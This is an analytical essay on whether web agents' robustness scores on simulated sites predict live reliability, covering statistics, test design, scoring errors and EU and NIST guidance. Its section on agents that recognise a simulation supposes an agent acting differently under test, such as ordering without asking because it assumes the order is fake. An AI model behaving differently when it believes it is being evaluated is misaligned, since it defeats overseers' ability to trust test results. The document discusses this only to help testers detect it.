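WebForge's tasks might favour some models, because a model may find it easier to follow pages and instructions written by a model from the same family. In the wedding example, Gemini-3-Pro drafted the task and Claude-4.5-Opus revised it, and models from these two families took the first three places. There is no direct evidence of this effect, and Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5-Sonnet may just be better agents. A developer could test for it by generating half the tasks with other models and checking whether the ranking changes.

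The experiments by Chae and colleagues provide better evidence on ranking, although they weren't designed for that. The team tested eight versions of two small models on both Online-Mind2Web and WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks. The training data came from VeriEnv's clones, from Synatra (which turns website tutorials into examples), or from the Agent Data Protocol (ADP), the collection of existing datasets that helped Llama.

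| Model and training | WebArena-Lite (simulated) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | Live minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, VeriEnv | 13.9% | 20.5% | 6.5 |
| Llama, VeriEnv | 12.7% | 24.5% | 11.8 |
| Llama, ADP | 9.1% | 24.1% | 15.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 7.9% | 13.2% | 5.3 |
| Qwen, ADP | 6.1% | 11.4% | 5.3 |
| Llama, Synatra | 6.1% | 14.5% | 8.5 |
| Qwen, Synatra | 3.6% | 14.5% | 10.9 |
| Llama, untrained | 3.0% | 11.4% | 8.3 |

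Eight agents form 28 pairs, and in 25 of these the two agents have different scores on both tests. The simulated and live tests agree on which agent is better in 20 of those 25 pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. The rank correlation is about 0.74, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

This is encouraging, but the agents aren't independent, because they are all variants of two models. The two tests' rankings match most clearly where the differences between agents are large, but the top agent is not the same. A developer who relied on WebArena-Lite would choose the Qwen model trained with VeriEnv, while the Llama model with the same training did better on live sites. Chance could explain that reversal, as the two are only about one point apart on the simulated test. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so some disagreement would be likely even if both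 used live sites.

Training on simulated sites can distort how agents rank on them. Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B and its successor, Fara1.5-9B, on held-out tasks from six of their simulated sites. Only the successor had trained on those sites. It led by 53 points there (71.8% to 18.8%), but by only 29 points on Online-Mind2Web (63.4% to 34.1%). Part of the larger lead probably reflects familiarity with the test sites. An equally good agent from another developer could rank too low because it hadn't trained on them.

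These comparisons all rank agents by the tasks they complete, not by robustness. A strong agent may come first on both a simulated and a live benchmark even if pop-ups affect it more than they affect its rivals. Checking whether a robustness ranking carries over would require each agent's retention on both kinds of site. Retention can't be calculated from WebForge's published results, because each model has only one overall score, with the disturbances included and no clean baseline.

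### Predicting the live success rate

A developer can't predict how often an agent will succeed on a live shop from a correct ranking alone. All eight agents in the table scored higher on live sites than in simulation, but the gap ranged from 5 to 15 points, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other. The untrained Qwen model and the Llama model with ADP training were about one point apart on WebArena-Lite but 11 points apart on live sites.

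Simulated tasks can be harder than live ones in other benchmarks too. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 7.4% of InfiniteWeb's own tasks before training, compared with 23.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Yuan and colleagues argue that controlled sites overstate robustness because they lack pop-ups and delays. That may be true when the tasks are otherwise identical, but a simulated benchmark with long or complicated tasks can still give a lower score than a live one, so a simulated score isn't necessarily an upper limit on the live score.

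These pairs of scores don't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the tasks change along with the sites. Measuring it would require the same agent to attempt the same tasks on a simulated site and on the live site it imitates, and the main results of these studies don't include this comparison. Awadallah and colleagues came closest, with replicas that correspond to four live sites, but for those sites they report only how the models did on the originals.

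With these replicas, the missing comparison would be fairly simple to run. A tester would choose tasks that are possible on both versions, such as finding a recipe with a certain rating, and adjust the details where the data differ. The agent would have the same browser, step limit and judge on both, and no training on the replicas, since this could raise its scores there more than on the live sites. Suppose it attempted 170 tasks on both versions with these results:

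| | Succeeds on the live site | Fails on the live site |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the replica | 110 | 30 |
| Fails on the replica | 10 | 20 |

The agent scores 82% on the replicas and 71% on the live sites. The gap is about 12 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The tester could then examine the 30 tasks that the agent completed only on the replicas. If a consent dialog stopped it in 12 of them, adding that dialog to the replicas should narrow the gap. The tester should count blocked visits separately, because they don't measure how closely the replicas' pages match the live ones.

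## What a good score in simulation can certify

Suppose a developer reports that an agent completes 95% of its tasks on simulated websites with pop-ups, failed clicks and slow pages. A company can't predict the agent's success rate on live websites from this score alone, because it also needs to know how often each of these conditions occurs in its own tasks and how often the agent will meet something the developer didn't simulate.

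### Reliability as a weighted sum

An agent's live reliability, for a given group of users, is the share of their tasks that it completes correctly. To connect this with simulated scores, we can sort the tasks by the conditions the agent meets, such as no disturbance, a pop-up or a failed click, and put each task in exactly one group. Then

*R* = *w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*S*ₙ + *w*₀*S*₀,

where *S*₁ is the success rate under the first condition and *w*₁ is the share of tasks in which that condition occurs. The last term covers all the conditions that nobody simulated. The weights, including *w*₀, add up to 1.

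A simulation can supply *S*₁ to *S*ₙ if the agent does equally well under the same condition on a live site. The studies of cloned and generated websites don't establish this, but the calculations below assume it, because a good score can mislead even if the assumption holds. The simulation doesn't supply any of the weights.

The choice of weights can change which agent looks better. Bai and colleagues report each model's average over StressWeb's seven settings, weighting each equally. Two of those settings require an unexpected double-click, so the average would describe live reliability if two in seven live tasks did too. The last column of the table uses weights of 80% for the clean setting, 10% for pop-ups, 5% for random failures and 5% for DOM noise. These weights are illustrative but probably closer to ordinary browsing.

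| Model | Equal weights | Illustrative weights |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.7 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.7 | 53.1 |

Opus and Sonnet tie under equal weights, with GPT-5.2 two points behind. Under the other weights, Sonnet leads Opus by 2.3 points and GPT-5.2 ties with Opus. Sonnet gains because Opus's main advantage was in the double-click settings, which these weights exclude. About 2.0 of the 2.3 points come from Sonnet's higher clean score, so a robustness benchmark with weights like these mostly measures performance without perturbations.

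Other users could reasonably prefer Opus. If the only disturbance were a double-click with a notice, Opus would score higher than Sonnet once this affected more than about a quarter of tasks, as it might in a company that works mainly in an online file store. A test with 149 tasks is also too small to establish a difference of 2.3 points. The scores are shares of checkpoints, so a user can't work out from them how many whole tasks either model would finish.

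The surveys of live websites can't supply the weights directly, because they count sites or pages and the weights are shares of tasks. A developer could estimate the weights by recording what happens in the browser during a sample of live tasks and sorting the runs by condition. The recording has to be separate from the agent's own account, since an agent that doesn't notice a failed click won't report it.

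### Conditions nobody simulated

If an agent completes a share *S* of tasks under the simulated conditions, and these conditions cover all but *w*₀ of its live use, its reliability must be between

(1 − *w*₀)*S* and (1 − *w*₀)*S* + *w*₀.

If an agent scores 95% in a simulation that leaves out 10% of its live use, its live reliability could be anywhere from 85.5%, if it always fails under the missing conditions, to 95.5%, if it always succeeds under them. More simulated runs can't narrow this range. To guarantee a live reliability of 90% with the same score, the simulation would have to cover at least 94.7% of the agent's live use.

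The missing share, *w*₀, is uncertain. If 30 of 300 recorded live tasks involved a condition that the simulation lacks, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The true share could easily be 13%, which would reduce the guaranteed reliability from 85.5% to about 83%.

Blocked visits and A/B experiments are obvious candidates for *w*₀. The user's wording, which perturbations of a website leave unchanged, is a less obvious one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks: GAIA, where a general assistant has to browse the web and work with files, and τ-bench, where an agent handles customer service requests. They rephrased each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They also injected faults into the agents' use of software tools with a probability of 0.2, and changed details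 such as the names and formats of data.

Most models kept nearly all of their clean score under the faults and the format changes, but their sensitivity to rephrasing varied much more. An agent could therefore pass a fault test and still fail when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

The high scores under faults also seem to conflict with StressWeb, where every perturbation lowered every model's score. The agents in the first study mostly called software tools, which return explicit error messages, whereas StressWeb's agents had to work out from the page that a click had failed. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that their perturbations represent only some of the changes agents face. High retention may mean that an agent is robust or that the test was mild. A tester can distinguish the two by increasing severity until some agents fail.

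### Combined perturbations

The weighted sum treats a pop-up combined with a failed click as a separate condition, with its own weight and success rate. A tester who has measured pop-ups and failed clicks only one at a time doesn't know the success rate for the combination, so its weight belongs in *w*₀.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks on the clean site, 80% with pop-ups and 80% with failed clicks. Each perturbation alone cuts its success rate by a ninth, so multiplying the two effects gives an estimate of about 71% with both (0.9 × (0.8/0.9)²). But if both perturbations make the agent fail the same difficult tasks, it might still complete 80%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's components without evidence that they fail independently, and the same caution applies to combining the effects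 of perturbations.

An agent that can handle failed clicks and pop-ups separately could also complete almost no tasks when the two occur together. For example, an agent might judge whether its click added a laptop to the basket by checking whether the screen changed. If the click fails, the screen stays the same and the agent tries again. If a pop-up appears after a successful click, the agent closes it and carries on. But if the click fails and a pop-up appears at the same moment, the screen changes, so the agent wrongly concludes that the click worked, closes the pop-up and moves on without having added the laptop. Testing the two perturbations separately would never reveal this mistake.

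Combining changes can also be harmless. A slow connection might delay a pop-up until the agent has finished, making slow pages with pop-ups no harder than slow pages alone.

A factorial design measures such effects by testing combinations systematically. For two perturbations it has four settings: neither, each one alone, and both. The interaction between them is

*S*(both) − *S*(first only) − *S*(second only) + *S*(neither).

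If the interaction is zero, the losses add up. In the example above, two losses of 10 points each would leave a score of 70%, so a score of 20% with both perturbations would mean an interaction of −50 points.

The number of combinations doubles with each added perturbation. StressWeb has five perturbations that can occur together, counting the two double-click versions as one. Testing all 32 combinations on its 149 tasks would take 4,768 runs per model, compared with 1,043 in the published test. Testing a well-chosen half of the combinations would take 2,384 runs and could still measure the effect of each perturbation and each pair, provided that no important effect depends on three or more at once. Pan and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which vary several factors together, for testing AI systems efficiently.

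### Severity and extrapolation

Engineers often test a product under exaggerated stress so that failures appear sooner, a method called accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues extend it to AI agents by treating injected errors and faulty tools as the stress. But to estimate how often a product will fail in normal use, engineers need to know how the failure rate changes with stress.

A severity sweep provides this information by repeating the test at several severity levels. The table shows why one level isn't enough, using the imaginary agent described earlier, which abandons a seven-action task if a single retry fails. For each probability that an action fails, the table compares the agent's true success rate with a straight-line estimate drawn from 100% at no failures to the agent's score at 0.35, StressWeb's only setting.

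| Probability that an action fails | True success rate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 66% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.02 | 99.7% | 97% |

At a failure probability of 0.02, the straight line predicts that 3.4% of tasks will fail, about twelve times the true figure of 0.3%. The agent fails a task only when two attempts in a row fail, so the share of tasks it fails falls much faster than the failure probability. Results at three or four failure probabilities would show the curve.

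The results of even a full sweep can't be extended to a different kind of failure. At a high failure probability, an agent might run out of steps, which would hardly ever happen at 0.02. At a low probability, it might instead fail because it so rarely sees a click fail that it assumes every click works. A tester therefore has to read some of the failed runs at each level to check that they have the same cause.

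### How many tasks, and how many websites

A perfect score also leaves some doubt about an agent's true failure rate. If that rate were *p* and the tasks were independent, the agent's chance of completing all 149 tasks in one StressWeb setting would be (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁹. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 2%, so a perfect score puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 2%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 independent tasks without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000.

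StressWeb's tasks probably aren't independent, because they share ten websites. An agent that can't use one site's date picker may fail every booking task there. With *n* tasks, an average of *m* tasks per site and a correlation *ρ* between outcomes on the same site, the effective number of independent tasks is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

For StressWeb, *n* is 149 and *m* is 14.9. If *ρ* were 0.2, which is an assumption rather than a published figure, the effective number would be about 39, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 2% to about 7.4%.

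Writing more tasks for the same ten sites would help little, because the effective number of tasks could never exceed 50 (10/0.2) and the bound could never fall below 5.8%. Spreading 149 tasks over 149 sites would lower the bound much more. But sites from one generator may share a style of menu or form, in which case outcomes on different sites are correlated too.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. In the paper's data from 22 language models, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. A claim about live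 websites is about a wider population, so it has to allow for the choice of websites as well as tasks.

This kind of uncertainty can create a false trend, as data from self-driving cars show. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 times that test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. Assuming the events were independent, that trend was 1.9 standard errors from zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after correcting for this, the trend was only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

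Running every task several times also shows whether the agent succeeds consistently. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90% of tasks, and another has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both average 90%, but if each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five attempts for 90% of tasks, and the second for only about 59% (0.9⁵).

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. Over many runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.64. A company could deal with the first agent's failures by giving those tasks to a person, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second agent will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models they tested, and only small gains in overall reliability across models released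 over 24 months.

### Errors in scoring

A tester can count only the failures that the scoring detects. For example, a script may check that the shop's database contains an order for the right laptop, but not that it contains only one. An agent that orders two laptops after a server error would then pass. If the script detects only half of all failures, a tester who records no failures in 149 independent tasks would have to put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 4% instead of 2%.

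Scoring errors can be common even in well-known benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They used only the other 26 for their main results. The models were more accurate on these 26 tasks, but their robustness didn't reliably improve.

Arithmetic offers one possible explanation. If a script wrongly fails a tenth of all correct runs, the clean and perturbed scores both fall by a tenth, and retention stays the same. Wrong passes don't cancel in this way, and they make an agent look more robust than it is. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks on a clean site and 48% with pop-ups, a retention of 80%. If the script wrongly passes a tenth of the failed runs, the scores become 64% and 53.2%, and retention rises to 83%.

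In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the EU recommend that evaluators check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. For a robustness test, this sample should include runs scored as successful under every perturbation, because some may be failures wrongly marked as passes. The guidance doesn't cover agents in depth, but refers readers to more specialised work, including Zhu and colleagues' work on rigorous agent benchmarks.

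A success rate also counts all failures equally. Suppose one agent fails 5% of shopping tasks and always reports that it couldn't place the order. Another fails only 2%, but in half of those failures it buys a non-refundable £400 laptop that the user didn't want. The second agent has the higher success rate, but its unwanted purchases cost users an average of £4 per task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent causes 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

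### Tuning to the test

A developer who knows how a test generates its perturbations can prepare an agent for them. If every simulated pop-up has a grey cross in the top right corner, training will teach the agent to look for one. Ordinary debugging has the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. An agent could also pass all of WAREX's fault tests by refreshing whenever something goes wrong.

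Training on the test sites probably inflated Fara1.5-9B's lead over its predecessor in ordinary success, and could inflate retention too. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying weaknesses, creating a false sense of security.

Repeated testing can inflate a score without any training. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of an agent on the same 149 tasks, and each version would complete 90% of such tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 94% on average, though no version is better than the others. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on new tasks.

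New random draws from the same generator don't fully solve the problem, since they might only change a pop-up's text and colour. A stricter test would use pop-ups designed by a different team, with other layouts and ways of closing them. If retention were 98% on the familiar designs and 80% on the new ones, 80% would be the better estimate for unfamiliar websites.

An independent organisation could also keep the test secret. In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, developers volunteer their models for tests on data they haven't seen. The first three tasks are in image analysis, so it doesn't test web agents yet, but a similar arrangement could work for simulated sites. The organisers would also have to prevent developers from learning the test by submitting many times.

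### Agents that recognise a simulation

A simulated website can be easy to recognise from signs such as a "localhost" address, a catalogue of 15 products, invented company names and no advertising. An agent that recognised these signs might behave differently, for example by checking its work more carefully or by placing an order without asking because it assumed the order wasn't real. Its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour on a live shop.

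How much this affects web agents is unclear. The perturbation studies compare simulated sites with and without faults, and both versions share most of these signs. A tester could run the same tasks on two copies of a site, one with a "localhost" address and placeholder names and the other with a realistic address, a larger catalogue and plausible names. To keep the difficulty equal, the extra products should be ones the agent doesn't need to search through. If the agent double-checked its orders on only one copy, the tester would know that it responds to these signs. Equal behaviour would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the agent might have recognised both copies as simulations.

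### How long a result lasts

A robustness score describes one version of an agent under one set of conditions, and both can change. Pan and colleagues argue that changing a model, prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence, so the developer should document the change and retest whatever it affects. In the WAREX tests, adding a few sentences to the prompt produced a large gain, and a company could lose such a gain by editing a vendor's prompt.

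The web also changes while the agent stays the same. A new design for a widely used consent dialog could lower the success rate under that condition. If shops showed dialogs to more visitors, the weight of the condition would rise. A frozen simulation would give the agent the same score next year despite either change. NIST (2026) describes monitoring after deployment as necessary to confirm that a system works as expected in real use and to detect drift.

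Monitoring has to record how often people use the agent in order to calculate a failure rate, since ten complaints could come from 100 tasks or 100,000. The same records can supply the weights for the formula and show which conditions to add to the simulation. A sensible policy would be to repeat the simulated test after any change to the agent and to revise the simulation when the recorded conditions change.

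### What official guidance and law require

NIST's guidance for testing AI systems is voluntary. The most relevant document is a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, which covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST acknowledges in its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective.

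A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), has a wider scope. It presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes, including assessments of agents. A company could include a simulated web test in such an assessment, but following the framework wouldn't certify that an agent is reliable.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle and resilient to errors and faults, according to the European Commission's summary and text of *Article 15*. In the instructions for use, providers must also declare the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. Whether a web agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants could qualify, but one that compares laptop prices probably wouldn't.

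The article doesn't specify an appropriate level of retention or prescribe a particular web test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness. Technical standards are meant to supply more detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including robustness and conformity assessment.

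These standards have taken longer than planned. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make them available by the last quarter of 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft that is not sector-specific. Such a general standard could allow simulated web tests as evidence, but is unlikely to specify which pop-ups or delays to simulate.

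The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations under its safety and security chapter to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. This is the clearest official demand for external validity, but it applies to models rather than finished agents. A simulated website with a fixed starting state helps with reproducibility, while external validity needs separate evidence, such as results for the same tasks on live sites.

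None of this makes a simulated web score officially accepted proof of live reliability. Private certification schemes can set their own rules, so a buyer offered a certificate should ask which conditions the scheme tested, who chose them, and which changes to the agent would invalidate the certificate.

### What simulation does well

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. If an agent orders two laptops after a simulated server error, the developer learns something important from a single run, even without knowing how often such errors occur. Someone still has to check that a live shop could respond the same way, because simulations can also produce failures that few users will meet, as with StressWeb's unexplained double-clicks.

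Simulation saves the most work when testing rare events. If a shop accepts an order but returns an error once in 1,000 tasks, a tester would need about 20,000 live tasks to see 20 cases, and each task might cost money. A simulation can trigger the error in every run, so 20 runs are enough to get a first idea of what the agent does. If the agent orders twice in half of those runs, and the error does occur once in 1,000 live tasks, about one task in 2,000 will produce a duplicate order. That would hardly change the agent's success rate, but a company that places a million orders a year would have about 500 unwanted ones.

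Kara and colleagues compare their method to the stress tests and fault injection that developers run on other software before release. Developers also use such tests to catch regressions, where a new version fails at something an old version could do. Catching regressions doesn't require an estimate of live reliability, because both versions run on the same simulated sites.

Suppose the old and new versions of an agent are tested on the same 149 tasks. Both complete 130, only the old version completes another nine, only the new version completes one, and neither completes the remaining nine. The old version scores 93% and the new one 88%. If the versions were equally good and the ten tasks on which they differ were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The developer has good reason to delay the release and read the new version's runs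 on the nine tasks that only the old version completed. If all nine are on the same site, the statistical evidence is weaker, but the fault may be easier to find.

A company can also require agents to pass tests in simulation before they work on live sites. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production, with stricter levels for agents that act without human approval. An agent that places duplicate orders in a simulated shop shouldn't be given a real credit card, but one that passes can move on to supervised tests on live sites.

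### The narrowest defensible claim

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For a web agent, the definition has to specify whether a correct order counts as a success if the agent also subscribed the user to a newsletter. It should also specify how to count a run in which the agent correctly reports that a task is impossible. Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person for help.

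The operating conditions include the agent's software and step limit as well as the websites and perturbations. The evidence includes the number of runs, the accuracy of the scoring and any earlier use of the same test during development. With these details, a tester whose agent had a perfect score on StressWeb's pop-up setting could defend the following claim:

> In October 2026, this version of the agent attempted 149 tasks once each on ten simulated websites, using its published prompt, browser and limit of 100 steps. The sites showed pop-ups of a stated design and frequency. Neither the agent nor its developers had used these sites or pop-ups before. The agent completed every task, according to scripts that matched human judgments on a sample of runs. For similar tasks on other sites from this generator, with the same pop-ups, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 7.4%.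 This bound assumes that the ten sites are a random sample of those the generator can produce, and that outcomes on the same site have a correlation of 0.2.
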